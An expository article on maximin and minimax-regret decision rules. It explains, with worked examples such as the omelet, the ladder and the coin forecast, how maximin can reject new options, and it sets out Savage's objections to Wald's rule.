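# Why maximin decision rules can reject new options, and Savage's objections to Wald

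## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Maximin is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty. It selects the option whose worst possible result is best. The statistician Abraham Wald put it at the centre of a theory of statistical decisions that he developed between 1939 and 1950, and economists, engineers and philosophers have used it since. Because the rule is cautious, it can reject a new option when the chooser knows what the present option is worth but knows only a range for the new one. The statistician Leonard J. Savage objected that such a chooser could go on ignoring evidence, however relevant it was.

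To follow that dispute, the reader needs a few concepts from decision theory, the study of how to choose when results depend on facts the chooser does not know.

### States, options and payoffs

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, introduced the tools with the example of a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth, still unbroken, may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away without inspecting it.

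A *state* is one possible combination of all the unknown facts relevant to a choice. Here the two states are that the egg is good and that it is rotten. Savage described the result of each option in each state in words, such as a six-egg omelet, a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, or no omelet and five good eggs destroyed. We can score these results by giving one point for each egg that ends up in an omelet and subtracting half a point for washing the saucer.

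| Option | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 6 | 0 |
| Break into saucer | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Throw away | 5 | 5 |

The numbers in the table are *payoffs*. A payoff is the expected utility an option yields in a given state. Utility measures how much the chooser values a result, and the expectation averages over any chance that remains within the state, though none remains in the kitchen example. Savage calls this income. When a planner chooses for a whole population, the payoff is usually the average outcome across its members, and economists call it welfare.

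The chooser draws up the list of states, and the decision can depend heavily on it. Suppose the cook is unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Savage splits the states further, which gives four, because the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelet. This method cannot cover possibilities that nobody has thought of. The economist Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that decision theory assumes a complete list and leaves the "unknown unknowns" aside.

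If the cook knew the probability p that the egg is rotten, she could average each row of the table. The bowl gives 6 − 6p, the saucer 5.5 − p, and throwing the egg away gives 5. The bowl is best when p is below 0.1, the saucer is best between 0.1 and 0.5, and throwing the egg away is best above 0.5. The choice is harder when she has no value for p that she would stand behind. Some people think no such probability exists. Savage describes Wald as an "objectivist", someone who thinks probability belongs to repeatable chance events and is meaningless for a one-off fact. Manski considers a more practical case, in which a planner could write down probabilities but would not find them credible. Savage eventually rejected the premise that the probabilities can be unknown, because he thought that a person with consistent preferences already has a probability for every state, so the rules below are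 for people who are not persuaded by his view.

### Dominance

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Suppose the cook had a fourth option, to break the egg into the saucer and then throw it away whatever it looks like. That scores 4.5 in both states. Throwing the egg away unseen scores 5 in both, so it dominates the fourth option, and the cook has no reason to choose the fourth.

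*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes respect for dominance as "close to universally accepted" among prescriptions for choice. Savage's account of dominance suggests that this is because two people can assign very different probabilities to the states and still agree about which options dominate which, provided they agree on which states they can rule out.

But dominance rarely decides a choice. A single state in which the ranking flips is enough to block it, and an option that anyone takes seriously usually does better than each alternative in some state. In the omelet table, the bowl is best if the egg is good, the bin is best if it is rotten, and the saucer lies between them in both columns, so none of the three dominates another. Adding states mostly makes dominance rarer, because the ranking could flip in any of them. Manski calls the choice among undominated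 options the "fundamentally hard part" of the subject.

### Worst payoffs and regrets

Write w(c, s) for the payoff of option c in state s. The *worst-case payoff* of c is the smallest value of w(c, s) over all the states on the list. *Maximin* picks the option for which that smallest value is largest:

maximise over c: min over s of w(c, s).

The worst-case payoffs are 0 for the bowl, 4.5 for the saucer and 5 for throwing the egg away, so a cook who follows maximin throws the egg away without checking it.

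Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, traces the maximin rule to John von Neumann's theory of games, which Wald adapted by making Nature the second player. The chooser picks an option first, and Nature then picks the state that is worst for that option. The game is a way to describe the calculation, and a chooser can use the rule without believing that Nature is hostile.

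*Regret* starts from a different comparison. The regret of an option in a state is the best payoff attainable in that state minus the payoff of the option chosen:

R(c, s) = max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s).

The best payoff is 6 if the egg is good and 5 if it is rotten. Subtracting each row of the payoff table from these two values gives the regrets.

| Option | Egg good | Egg rotten | Largest regret |
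|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Break into saucer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Throw away | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over c: max over s of R(c, s).

A cook who follows minimax regret uses the saucer, while one who follows maximin throws the egg away. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, 4.5 for the saucer and 5 for throwing the egg away, so the half point for washing up decides the choice. Raising the saucer's payoff with a good egg from 5.5 to 100 would not change it. Minimax regret also counts the point lost by throwing away a good egg, which is more than the half point lost by washing the saucer.

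Manski gives the general version for a planner who must put everyone on treatment A or everyone on treatment B. The evidence shows only that the average outcome lies between L<sub>A</sub> and U<sub>A</sub> under A, and between L<sub>B</sub> and U<sub>B</sub> under B. Every combination is possible, and neither treatment is sure to be better. Maximin picks the treatment with the higher lower bound. The regret from choosing A is largest if A turns out at its lower bound and B would have reached its upper bound, a shortfall of U<sub>B</sub> − L<sub>A</sub>. The largest regret from choosing B is U<sub>A</sub> − L<sub>B</sub>. Minimax regret picks the treatment whose largest regret is smaller, so it uses the upper bounds as well as the lower ones.

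The word "regret" is slightly misleading. Savage disliked it because it is too charged with emotion and because it suggests that the chooser eventually finds out what she missed, which she may never do. Regret is a difference between two payoffs, whether or not anybody feels it. For medical decisions, Manski (2026) defines it in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* as the expected welfare a patient loses when the clinician picks the inferior treatment.

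Savage called regret "loss", which can confuse readers of the older literature because Wald generally used "loss" to mean a payoff with its sign reversed. Minimizing the largest loss in Wald's sense is the same as maximizing the smallest payoff, so his "minimax" is maximin under another name. Savage's "minimax rule" applies to loss in his own sense, so it is minimax regret.

### Mixtures

A chooser can also pick between the listed options at random. Savage gives the example of a man in a rental library who cannot decide between two detective stories and flips a coin. Flipping the coin is a third option, called a *mixture*. If a mixture takes option c with probability q and option d otherwise, its payoff in each state s is the weighted average q·w(c, s) + (1 − q)·w(d, s), and its regret is the same weighted average of the two regrets.

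Without the saucer, the cook must either break the egg into the bowl unchecked or throw it away. Throwing it away has a largest regret of 1, and using it has a largest regret of 5. If she instead rolls a die and uses the egg only on a six, her expected payoff is 5.17 if the egg is good and 4.17 if it is rotten, so her regret is 0.83 in both states. No other odds give a smaller largest regret, because a higher chance of using the egg raises her regret if it is rotten, and a lower chance raises it if the egg is good. Under maximin she would not roll the die, since doing so lowers her worst-case payoff from 5 to 4.17. A cook who knew p would also gain nothing by rolling it. As Savage observes, the expected payoff of a mixture is an average of the expected payoffs of its parts, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

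A planner can carry out the same mixture without drawing lots for the whole population. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) distinguishes two readings of q. It can be the probability that the planner treats everybody rather than nobody, or the fraction of the population that the planner treats. The formula is the same on both readings if one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, the treated group is a random slice of a large population, and welfare is the average outcome. In practice, drawing lots leaves the whole population on one treatment, possibly the wrong one, while a split delivers the weighted average of the two outcomes.

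Manski argues for splitting patients between treatments A and B as a form of diversification. Giving everyone A rules out the mistake of using B when A is better, but if B is better, every patient gets the worse treatment. Splitting the patients leaves both mistakes possible but limits the scale of each. Some people will object that patients who are alike in every known respect ought to get the same care, and a planner who accepts that objection cannot split them this way.

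### Decision rules that use data

A chooser can usually learn something before acting. Breaking the egg into the saucer, for example, is part of a plan to use the egg if it looks good and discard it otherwise. Savage proposed treating any such plan as a single choice that the chooser makes at the outset, and he summed this up with the proverb "Look before you leap". He admitted that nobody could follow it exactly, even to plan a picnic.

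Wald's framework makes the idea exact. A *decision rule*, which Wald called a statistical decision function, is a plan for what to choose given each possible data set, fixed before the data are seen. The number of possible rules grows quickly. In another of Savage's examples, a shopper can buy 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds of grapes after an observation with five possible outcomes, which allows 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 rules.

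A rule has two payoffs, its average if the egg is good and its average if the egg is rotten. Suppose that instead of using the saucer, the cook puts the egg in a glass of water, a less reliable test that doesn't reduce her payoff. Suppose also that a good egg floats one time in ten and a rotten egg eight times in ten. Consider the rule "bowl if it sinks, bin if it floats". If the egg is good, it sinks with probability 0.9 and the cook gets 6, or it floats with probability 0.1 and she gets 5, for an average of 5.9. If the egg is rotten, it floats with probability 0.8 and she gets 5, or it sinks with probability 0.2 and she gets 0, for an average of 4.

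In general, the payoff of a decision rule in a state is the average of the payoffs it leads to over all the samples that the state could produce, weighted by each sample's probability in that state. In symbols, if the rule c chooses c(x) when the data are x, its payoff in state s is E<sub>s</sub>[w(c(x), s)]. The calculation doesn't use the probabilities of the states themselves, so the cook needs to know how often rotten eggs float, but not how often eggs are rotten.

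Once every rule has a payoff in every state, the earlier definitions apply unchanged. The perverse rule "bowl if it floats, bin if it sinks" has payoffs of 5.1 and 1, so the sensible rule dominates it. Two more rules are *no-data rules*, which make the same choice whether the egg floats or sinks. Their payoffs are those of the plain options. Always using the bowl gives 6 and 0, and always using the bin gives 5 and 5.

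Manski shows that when there are two options, the regret of a rule in a given state is the probability that the data lead to the wrong choice, multiplied by how much worse that choice is than the right one. For the sensible rule, regret is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if the egg is good and 0.2 × 5 = 1 if it is rotten.

Wald's method scores the whole plan in advance across possible samples, most of which will never occur, rather than finding the best choice given the one sample the cook gets. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) therefore classes the theory as frequentist, meaning that it judges a procedure by how it would perform over repeated samples.

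### Worst state and worst-off person

"Maximin" is also used in the theory of justice, for the rule that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, shows how the same numbers can illustrate both uses. A worker is thinking of leaving a dull job worth 4 for a start-up that will turn out to be worth 1, 4, 6 or 7, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01. The average is 4.01, slightly better than the job, but the worst case is 1, so under maximin the worker stays. The probabilities can also be read as shares of a population. One policy then leaves a fifth of the people at 1 and the rest at 4, 6 or 7, while another gives everybody 4. "Maximin equity", as Buchak calls it, ranks the policies by their worst-off people instead of by the worst possible state, so it favours the second policy.

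Confusion about the term "maximin" usually comes from the work of the philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only when they work to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged, and economists came to call it the maximin criterion. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) says he carefully avoided that name and would keep it for choice under uncertainty. In an earlier article, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he used the name for his principle of equity but insisted that this principle and the rule for choice under uncertainty were "two very different things".

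Applying maximin to states of the world and applying it to people can lead to opposite choices. Suppose one policy leaves half the population at 0.2 and the other half at 1 in every state, and another gives everyone 0.5 in one state and 0.8 in the other. A planner who measures welfare by the average outcome and applies maximin to the states prefers the first policy, because its average is 0.6 in both states, while the second's could fall to 0.5. A planner who applies maximin to people prefers the second, because the worst-off person gets at least 0.5 rather than 0.2. In what follows, "worst case" means the worst state of the world. A planner with a special concern for the badly off can still use a welfare measure that gives their outcomes more weight.

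## When a worst-case comparison excludes a new option

In *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, Manski (2005) analyses a planner's choice between a treatment that doctors have used for years, the *status quo*, and a new one, the *innovation*. He assumes that past experience has revealed the average outcome of the status quo but not of the innovation. One of his examples is a drug regulator, which knows what the standard treatment does but has to judge the new one from biological theory, animal studies and small clinical trials.

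Let the payoff be the share of patients who recover. The status quo has a payoff of a = 0.5. The innovation has a payoff of b, and the planner knows only that b lies between L = 0.3 and U = 0.9. Each possible value of b is a state, and a is the same in every state.

### A status quo of known value

If a share d of the patients gets the innovation and the rest stay on the status quo, the average outcome is

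a(1 − d) + bd = a + d(b − a).

For any d above zero this is lowest when b = L, so the planner can be sure only of

a − d(a − L) = 0.5 − 0.2d.

Moving each tenth of the population to the innovation lowers this guarantee by 0.02, so maximin sets d = 0 and leaves everyone on the status quo. U does not appear in the expression, so the planner would make the same choice whether the innovation might cure everybody or could never do better than 0.51. Minimax regret, which does use U, would give the innovation to two thirds of the patients.

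The size of the possible shortfall doesn't matter either. With L = 0.499, the planner would still treat no patients with the innovation, even though it risks a loss of 0.001 for a possible gain of 0.4.

Comparing worst cases is generally a weaker test than dominance, because the worst cases of two options can come from different states. The two tests become almost identical when the status quo is worth the same in every state. If that value is 0.5, the innovation's worst case is at least 0.5 exactly when the innovation is at least as good as the status quo in every state. So maximin rejects the innovation if it is inferior in even one state. Manski thinks the rule deserves its reputation as "ultra-conservative" for this reason.

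The tests differ only when L is exactly 0.5. The innovation then dominates the status quo, since it can't be worse and might be better. But every share d has the same worst case, 0.5, so maximin ranks them equally. Maximin ranks the innovation above the status quo only if L is above 0.5.

Manski lets the planner maximize f(average outcome), where f is any increasing function, so she can value an increase from 0.5 to 0.9 very highly. Her maximin choice stays the same. Because f is increasing, the worst state for each share d is still b = L, and the share with the highest worst-case average still has the highest worst-case value of f.

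Maximin does not favour existing treatments as such, though. If the value of the treatment in use were known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.9, and a new treatment were certain to be worth 0.5, a planner using maximin would move every patient to the new one. Maximin favours the status quo in the running example because the planner knows its value and that value is above the innovation's lower bound.

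### A status quo whose value varies

The result depends heavily on the status quo having the same value in every state. Suppose instead that a disease has two strains, the planner doesn't know which is spreading, and each treatment's effect depends on the strain.

| Treatment | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Innovation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 60% on the innovation | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

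The innovation does not dominate the status quo, because it is worse against strain 2. If the planner has to treat everyone alike, maximin still picks the innovation, because its worst case is 0.4 and the status quo's is 0.2. If she can split the population and give the innovation to a fraction d, the average outcome is 0.2 + 0.4d under strain 1 and 0.5 − 0.1d under strain 2. The strain 1 average is lower until d reaches 0.6, and the strain 2 average is lower after that. The worst-case average is therefore highest, at 0.44, when 60% of patients get the innovation.

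An innovation gets a share in this way exactly when it is better than the status quo in every state where the status quo has its lowest payoff. When everyone is on the status quo, moving a small enough group to such an innovation raises the guarantee, because payoffs improve in those states and stay above the old minimum in all others. If there is even one such state where the innovation is no better, no share of it can raise the guarantee, because every split yields at most the status quo's lowest payoff there. In the strain example, the status quo has its lowest payoff only under strain 1, where the innovation is better. In the running example, it has its lowest payoff in every state, so the innovation has to be better in all of them.

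This argument needs a finite number of states. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves the negative half more generally and shows that it holds whatever trial data the planner might see. Keeping the status quo is a maximin choice if its lowest payoff over all states is also its lowest payoff over the states in which the innovation is no better. Maximin can therefore reject an innovation even when the status quo's payoff varies a good deal across states. If the innovation were worth 0.1 against strain 1 and 1 against strain 2, maximin would give it to nobody.

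Often a planner knows only a separate range of possible values for each treatment. Suppose the status quo is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, the innovation is worth between 0.45 and 0.9, and every combination is possible. The innovation has the higher lower bound, so the maximin choice is to give it to everyone, even though it might turn out 0.15 worse than the status quo. Manski adds that allowing the planner to split the population does not change this choice. A more general result in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski 2022) explains why. If both options are at their worst in the same state, the maximin choice is the better of the two in that state, and mixing in the other only lowers the guaranteed value. Mixing can help when the two worst cases never occur together, as with the two strains. A status quo of known value is at its worst in every state, including the one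 where the innovation is at its worst, so the maximin solution to the running example gives everyone the same treatment.

Uncertainty about the status quo doesn't always help the planner choose. If, as far as she knows, each treatment might cure nobody, the worst case for every split between them is 0, so maximin is indifferent among all splits. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* describes this as the typical result when both options could be arbitrarily bad.

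### Least favourable priors

When a planner can already mix several options, probabilities can help her tell whether a new one would raise her guarantee, even if she does not believe in any particular probabilities.

A *prior* assigns a probability to each state. For each prior π, V(π) is the highest expected payoff among the available options. A *least favourable prior* makes V(π) as low as possible. *Minimax Procedures*, a set of MIT lecture notes, presents it as Nature's best move in a game where Nature chooses the probabilities first and the chooser then responds.

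Each V(π) is a ceiling on what the planner can guarantee. The worst payoff of a mixture can't be higher than its average payoff under π, and that average can't be higher than V(π), the average of the best option. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that the planner can reach the lowest of these ceilings. If the options and the states are finite in number and she can mix the options freely, then

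max over mixtures m of [min over s of w(m, s)] = min over priors π of V(π).

This number is the guarantee, g. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022) point out in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* that mixtures are essential to the theorem. In the strain example, the best guarantee without mixing is 0.4, while the lowest ceiling is 0.44.

The theorem gives a test for new options: *a new option raises the guarantee above g exactly when its expected payoff is above g under every prior that was least favourable before it arrived.*

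To see that the condition is necessary, suppose the new option is worth at most g under some least favourable prior π. The old options are also worth at most g under π, because V(π) = g. Every mixture of old and new options is then worth at most g on average under π. A mixture's worst payoff cannot exceed its average, so adding the new option leaves the guarantee unchanged.

The condition is sufficient. Suppose the new option is worth more than g under every prior that was least favourable for the old menu. Adding the option raises the ceiling above g for each of those priors, and the ceilings for all other priors were already above g. By the minimax theorem, the new guarantee equals the lowest of the new ceilings, so it is also above g.

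When the status quo is the only option in the strain example, its expected payoff is lowest if strain 1 is certain, so that is the only least favourable prior. The innovation gets a share because its expected payoff under that prior is 0.6, more than the 0.2 that the status quo guarantees. Once both treatments are available, the least favourable prior changes to one that gives strain 1 a probability of 0.2, which makes both treatments worth 0.44.

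*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions (2026)* explains that in such a game the maximin choice also maximizes expected payoff under the least favourable prior. Other choices may do so too. A planner who believed that strain 1 had a probability of 0.2 would be indifferent between all splits of the population, and so would have no particular reason to choose 60%.

In the running example, the status quo is worth 0.5 under any prior. V(π) is therefore always 0.5, and every prior is least favourable, including the one that assigns probability 1 to the state where the innovation is worth only 0.3. To raise the guarantee, an innovation must be worth more than 0.5 under every prior. The demand for dominance arises because each state has a prior that assigns it probability 1, so the innovation must be better than the status quo in every state.

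The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states. Duanmu and colleagues give an example equivalent to a game where the chooser and Nature each name a number from the list 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., and whoever names the smaller number wins a point from the other. Whatever mixture the chooser uses, Nature can name a number that is almost certain to be smaller, so the chooser can guarantee nothing better than losing a point. The chooser can also respond to any prior π with a number that is almost certain to be smaller than Nature's, so V(π) is one point for every prior. The running example also has infinitely many states, one for each value of b, but it avoids this problem because the payoff of any split is linear in b. The worst case is therefore always at b = 0.3 or b = 0.9, and the planner can treat those as the only two states.

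### Hedging between incumbents

When a planner already has several options, a new one can raise the guarantee even if its payoff is below the old guarantee in some states. Suppose the planner has options A and B, and a third, C, becomes available. The payoffs are on a larger scale so that they are whole numbers.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| Half A, half B | 2 | 2 |
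| C (new) | 1 | 9 |
| Two thirds A, one third C | 3 | 3 |

The existing options A and B each have a worst-case payoff of 0, but an equal mixture of the two yields 2 in both states. The only least favourable prior gives each state a probability of one half, since under any other prior A or B would have an expected payoff above 2.

The new option, C, yields only 1 in state 1, which is less than the planner can already guarantee. But its expected payoff under the least favourable prior is 5, so it passes the test. The best mixture now leaves out B and chooses A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. It yields (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 1 = 3 in state 1 and (1/3) × 9 = 3 in state 2. No mixture can guarantee more, because under a prior that gives state 1 a probability of 3/4, A and C each have an expected payoff of 3 and B has an expected payoff of 1.

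Now consider a second planner whose only existing option pays 2 in both states, the same sure payoff the first planner starts with. If she gives any weight to C, her payoff in state 1 falls below 2, so maximin rejects C. The first planner can use C because she can offset the loss in state 1 by moving weight from B to A, but the second has no other option that could offset it. So whether maximin accepts a new option can depend on the other options available, even when two planners start with the same sure payoff.

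C dominates B, but the result doesn't depend on that. A new option worth 1 in state 1 and 3.5 in state 2 dominates neither incumbent, but it is worth 2.25 under the least favourable prior, and mixing it with A raises the guarantee to about 2.15.

The test can also exclude options that look safe. An option worth 1 in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2 has a better worst case than A or B, so a planner who could not mix options would choose it. But if the planner can mix, the test excludes it because it is worth only 1.75 under the least favourable prior.

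### Applying maximin to the gain over the status quo

Some planners will worry less about how bad the outcome could be than about whether the change could make things worse. Such a planner can apply maximin to the gain over the status quo:

maximise over c: min over s of [w(c, s) − w(status quo, s)].

Keeping the status quo scores 0 under this rule. Giving the innovation to a share d scores d times the innovation's smallest gain, which is above 0 only if the innovation is better in every state. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2021) calls this rule "maximin impact" and the ordinary version "maximin welfare", and notes that the two lead to the same choice when the planner knows the outcome under the status quo. In the running example, the gain rule subtracts 0.5 from every payoff, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

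When the status quo varies, the gain rule is often stricter. In the strain example, the innovation gains 0.4 under strain 1 and loses 0.1 under strain 2. Giving it to 60% of patients could lower the average outcome by 0.06 relative to the status quo, so the gain rule keeps everyone on the old treatment. The planner avoids that small loss but risks having only a fifth of the patients recover.

The requirement is even harder to meet when the two treatments have separate ranges. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, study data in which unrecorded differences between people may have influenced who received a treatment, so the data give only bounds on its effects. They show that ordinary maximin again compares the two lower bounds, whereas the gain rule treats a group only if the lower bound on its outcome with treatment is above the upper bound on its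 outcome without it. In the earlier example, where the status quo was worth between 0.4 and 0.6, the innovation's lower bound of 0.45 is high enough for ordinary maximin but not for the gain rule.

How much this matters in practice depends on the bounds. D'Adamo applied both rules to data from the Job Training Partnership Act study, which evaluated subsidized job training in the United States, and neither rule assigned anyone to training. Jin and colleagues used data from the same study but made different assumptions about what they could learn from the data. As they allowed for more hidden differences between participants, their worst-case policies became more selective and focused on people with more education and lower previous earnings.

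The gain rule compares the two options within each state. It is easily confused with a cruder test that compares the innovation's worst payoff with the status quo's best. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) criticizes the cruder test, which was standard in work on replacing a strategy already in use without doing worse. Suppose the status quo is worth 0.2 in one state and 0.5 in the other, and the innovation is worth 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. The gain rule accepts the innovation because it is better by 0.1 in both states. The cruder test rejects it because 0.3 is less than 0.5, and would also reject the status quo as a replacement for itself because 0.2 is less than 0.5.

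Petrik and colleagues also show that a mixture of new options can pass the gain rule when none of them would alone. In their example, the status quo pays 2 in one state and 1 in the other. One new option pays 3 and 1, and another pays 2 and 2, so each gains 1 in one state and nothing in the other. An equal mixture of the two gains 0.5 in both states. Ordinary maximin would put all the weight on the option that pays 2 and 2, since it has the highest worst case.

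A good argument for looking at gains is that the choice under ordinary maximin can change because of facts that don't affect the difference between the options. Suppose better nursing raises the recovery rate under strain 1 by 0.35 whichever treatment patients get. The status quo is now worth 0.55 under strain 1 and 0.5 under strain 2, and the innovation is worth 0.95 and 0.4. The innovation is still better by 0.4 under strain 1 and worse by 0.1 under strain 2. But the status quo is now at its worst under strain 2, where the innovation is inferior, so the share that maximin gives to the innovation falls from 60% to zero. The gain rule gives the same answer before and after, because subtracting one payoff from the other cancels the improvement from nursing.

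The weakness of the gain rule is that its answer depends on which option came first. If the innovation in the original strain example had been in use first, switching to the older treatment would have meant a loss of 0.4 under strain 1 and a gain of 0.1 under strain 2. The gain rule would then have rejected the older treatment and kept the innovation for everybody. Ordinary maximin would give the same 60 to 40 split of patients whichever treatment was already in use. A regulator who answers mainly for harm caused by a change might accept this dependence on history, but it is harder to justify for a planner who cares only about how many patients recover.

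## Savage's objection to Wald's rule

The planners so far have chosen without collecting new data. Wald devised his rule for statisticians, who do collect data, and Savage's main objection was that the rule could leave them with no reason to look at it.

### What Wald proposed

Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces the rule to Wald's 1939 paper on hypothesis testing. Wald asked the statistician to weight every possible error by how much it would matter. The *risk* of a procedure in a given state is the average weight of the errors it makes there. A statistician with a prior over the states could average each procedure's risks and pick the procedure with the lowest average. Wald thought the prior often does not exist or is unknown, and for those cases he proposed the procedure whose largest risk is smallest.

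Wald said little in the rule's favour. In 1939 he wrote that the choice "seems reasonable", and he was just as cautious in 1945, when he applied the same idea to the length of experiments. A US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, had complained during the war that statisticians' tests of naval shells used thousands of rounds, when a seasoned officer could often tell much earlier which method of firing was better. Wald responded with a test in which the experimenter makes one observation at a time and, after each, accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or continues. He could not find a test that needed the fewest observations on average both when the hypothesis was true and when it was false. He wrote that if we don't know how often such hypotheses are true, it is "perhaps more reasonable" to minimize the larger of the two averages.

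In his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald described the statistician's problem as a game against Nature. He conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. He also recommended the minimax solution as reasonable "in general" when the experimenter has no prior. Much of his interest in the rule was mathematical. Giocoli points out that Wald valued both minimax and priors as tools for proving theorems about which decision rules a statistician can safely ignore.

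Savage, who had worked with Wald in a wartime research group at Columbia, says that Wald always proposed the rule without any motivation, "saying simply that it might appeal to some". This is a little harsh, since Wald did say when he would use the rule. But he never explained why a statistician without a prior should care only about the worst state. Treating the problem as a game against Nature doesn't justify this if Nature isn't trying to win.

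Savage first published his objection in 1951, in a review of Wald's book for the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, written before Wald's death in December 1950. Much of the review is admiring. Savage called minimax the only rule of comparable generality since Bayes's in 1763 and suggested a use for it in group decisions. But he objected to the version based on payoffs instead of regrets, which he called "ultrapessimistic". He wrote that in some cases it leads to the absurd conclusion that "no amount of relevant experimentation should deter the actor" from behaving as though completely ignorant. *Econometrics For Decision Making* remarks that Savage did not elaborate on this statement, but he did so three years later in *The Foundations of Statistics*, with an example about a ladder.

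### The ladder

A man is about to use a ladder when he thinks it may be dangerously defective. He can throw it away and buy a new one, which costs him 1 whether or not the old one is defective. If he uses the old one and it is defective, he gets hurt and his payoff is −10. If he uses it and it is sound, he finishes the job and his payoff is 1.

Suppose he can also test the ladder for free, and the test is wrong 5% of the time whether the ladder is defective or sound. If the ladder is defective and he follows the result, he replaces it with probability 0.95 and gets hurt with probability 0.05, for an average of 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45. If the ladder is sound, his average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9.

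| Plan | Ladder defective | Ladder sound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Use it | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| Obey the test | −1.45 | 0.9 | −1.45 |

Under maximin, he should replace the ladder whatever the test shows, because −1.45 is worse than −1. A better test would not change this. If a plan gives him a probability ε of using the ladder when it is defective, its expected payoff in that case is −1 − 9ε, which is below −1 for any ε above zero. Even if the test passed only one defective ladder in a million, following it would have a worst case of −1.000009, so maximin would still require him to replace the ladder.

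He would reach the same verdict if he waited for the result and then applied maximin to the two basic options. A pass makes a defect less likely but doesn't rule it out, and maximin doesn't depend on how likely each possible state is.

Savage's claim that this happens with any observation, "however relevant", is slightly too strong. If the test never passed a defective ladder, following its result would have a worst case of −1, the same as replacing the ladder without testing it. Maximin would then allow either plan, and dominance would favour the test because following its result is better when the ladder is sound. The objection therefore applies to evidence that could mislead, which includes nearly all statistical evidence.

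Savage thought the result was "absurd on the face of it", but he did not derive a contradiction from the example, and a defender of maximin could reply that the man asked for the highest guarantee and got it. How persuasive that reply is depends on how much he gives up for the guarantee. Without any test, a man who maximized his expected payoff would replace the ladder if he thought the chance of a defect was above 18%. With the 5% test available, he would do better to follow its result unless he thought that chance was above 81%. Suppose he can run three independent tests of this kind and plans to use the ladder only if it passes all three. His average payoff is −1.0011 if the ladder is defective and 0.71 if it is sound. Under maximin, he would still replace the ladder without testing it, giving up 1.71 if it is sound to save 0.0011 if it is defective, which few people would want to do.

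Like the status quo worth 0.5 in the treatment example, replacing the ladder has the same payoff in every state, and the uncertain option is worse in one of them. Here the uncertain option is the old ladder, so the man's caution leads him to discard what he already has. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* presents its theorem about keeping the status quo as an echo of Savage's critique.

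If the man minimizes his largest regret instead, his choice depends on the test. The best attainable payoff is −1 if the ladder is defective and 1 if it is sound. Replacing the ladder therefore has a largest regret of 2, using it has a largest regret of 9, and obeying the 5% test has a largest regret of 0.45. He can reduce this to 0.38 by always replacing the ladder if it fails and using it with probability 0.85 if it passes.

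Savage also objected that maximin violates his *sure-thing principle*, which says that a state in which two options have the same payoff should not affect the choice between them. Suppose we add a third state to the ladder example, in which the man's house burns down that night and his payoff is −20 whatever he did about the ladder. Every plan now has a worst case of −20, so maximin ranks them all equally, including using the ladder after it has failed the test. By Savage's principle, the fire should not affect the man's choice. Minimax regret satisfies this requirement here, because every plan has zero regret in that state.

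### The coin forecast

Savage's other example has much lower stakes than the ladder, where a possible injury might make extreme caution seem sensible. He took the example from Hodges and Lehmann's *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* (1950), which works out minimax solutions to several estimation and prediction problems.

Someone watches n independent tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, p, is unknown. She then has to forecast the next toss by announcing a number p̂ between 0 and 1. She pays a fine of (1 − p̂)² if the coin lands heads and p̂² if it lands tails, so a confident forecast costs little if it is right and a lot if it is wrong. Her expected payoff in state p is

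−p(1 − p̂)² − (1 − p)p̂² = −(p̂ − p)² − p(1 − p).

The first term on the right depends on how far her announcement is from the true probability. The second is a loss she cannot avoid, because the next toss would be random even if she knew p.

If she announces one half, her expected payoff is −1/4 for every p. If the coin is fair, any other announcement has an expected payoff below −1/4. The only way to guarantee −1/4 is therefore to announce one half every time, and the maximin rule is

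p̂ = 1/2, whatever tosses she has seen.

After 90 heads in 100 tosses, she would still announce 0.5. As with the ladder, one option has the same value in every state, and in one state (here, the fair coin) she can only do worse by choosing another option.

The smallest fine she could expect in state p is p(1 − p), which she would pay by announcing p itself. Subtracting this unavoidable part leaves a regret of (p̂ − p)². If x of the n tosses were heads, the minimax regret rule is

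p̂ = x/n + (1/2 − x/n)/(1 + √n).

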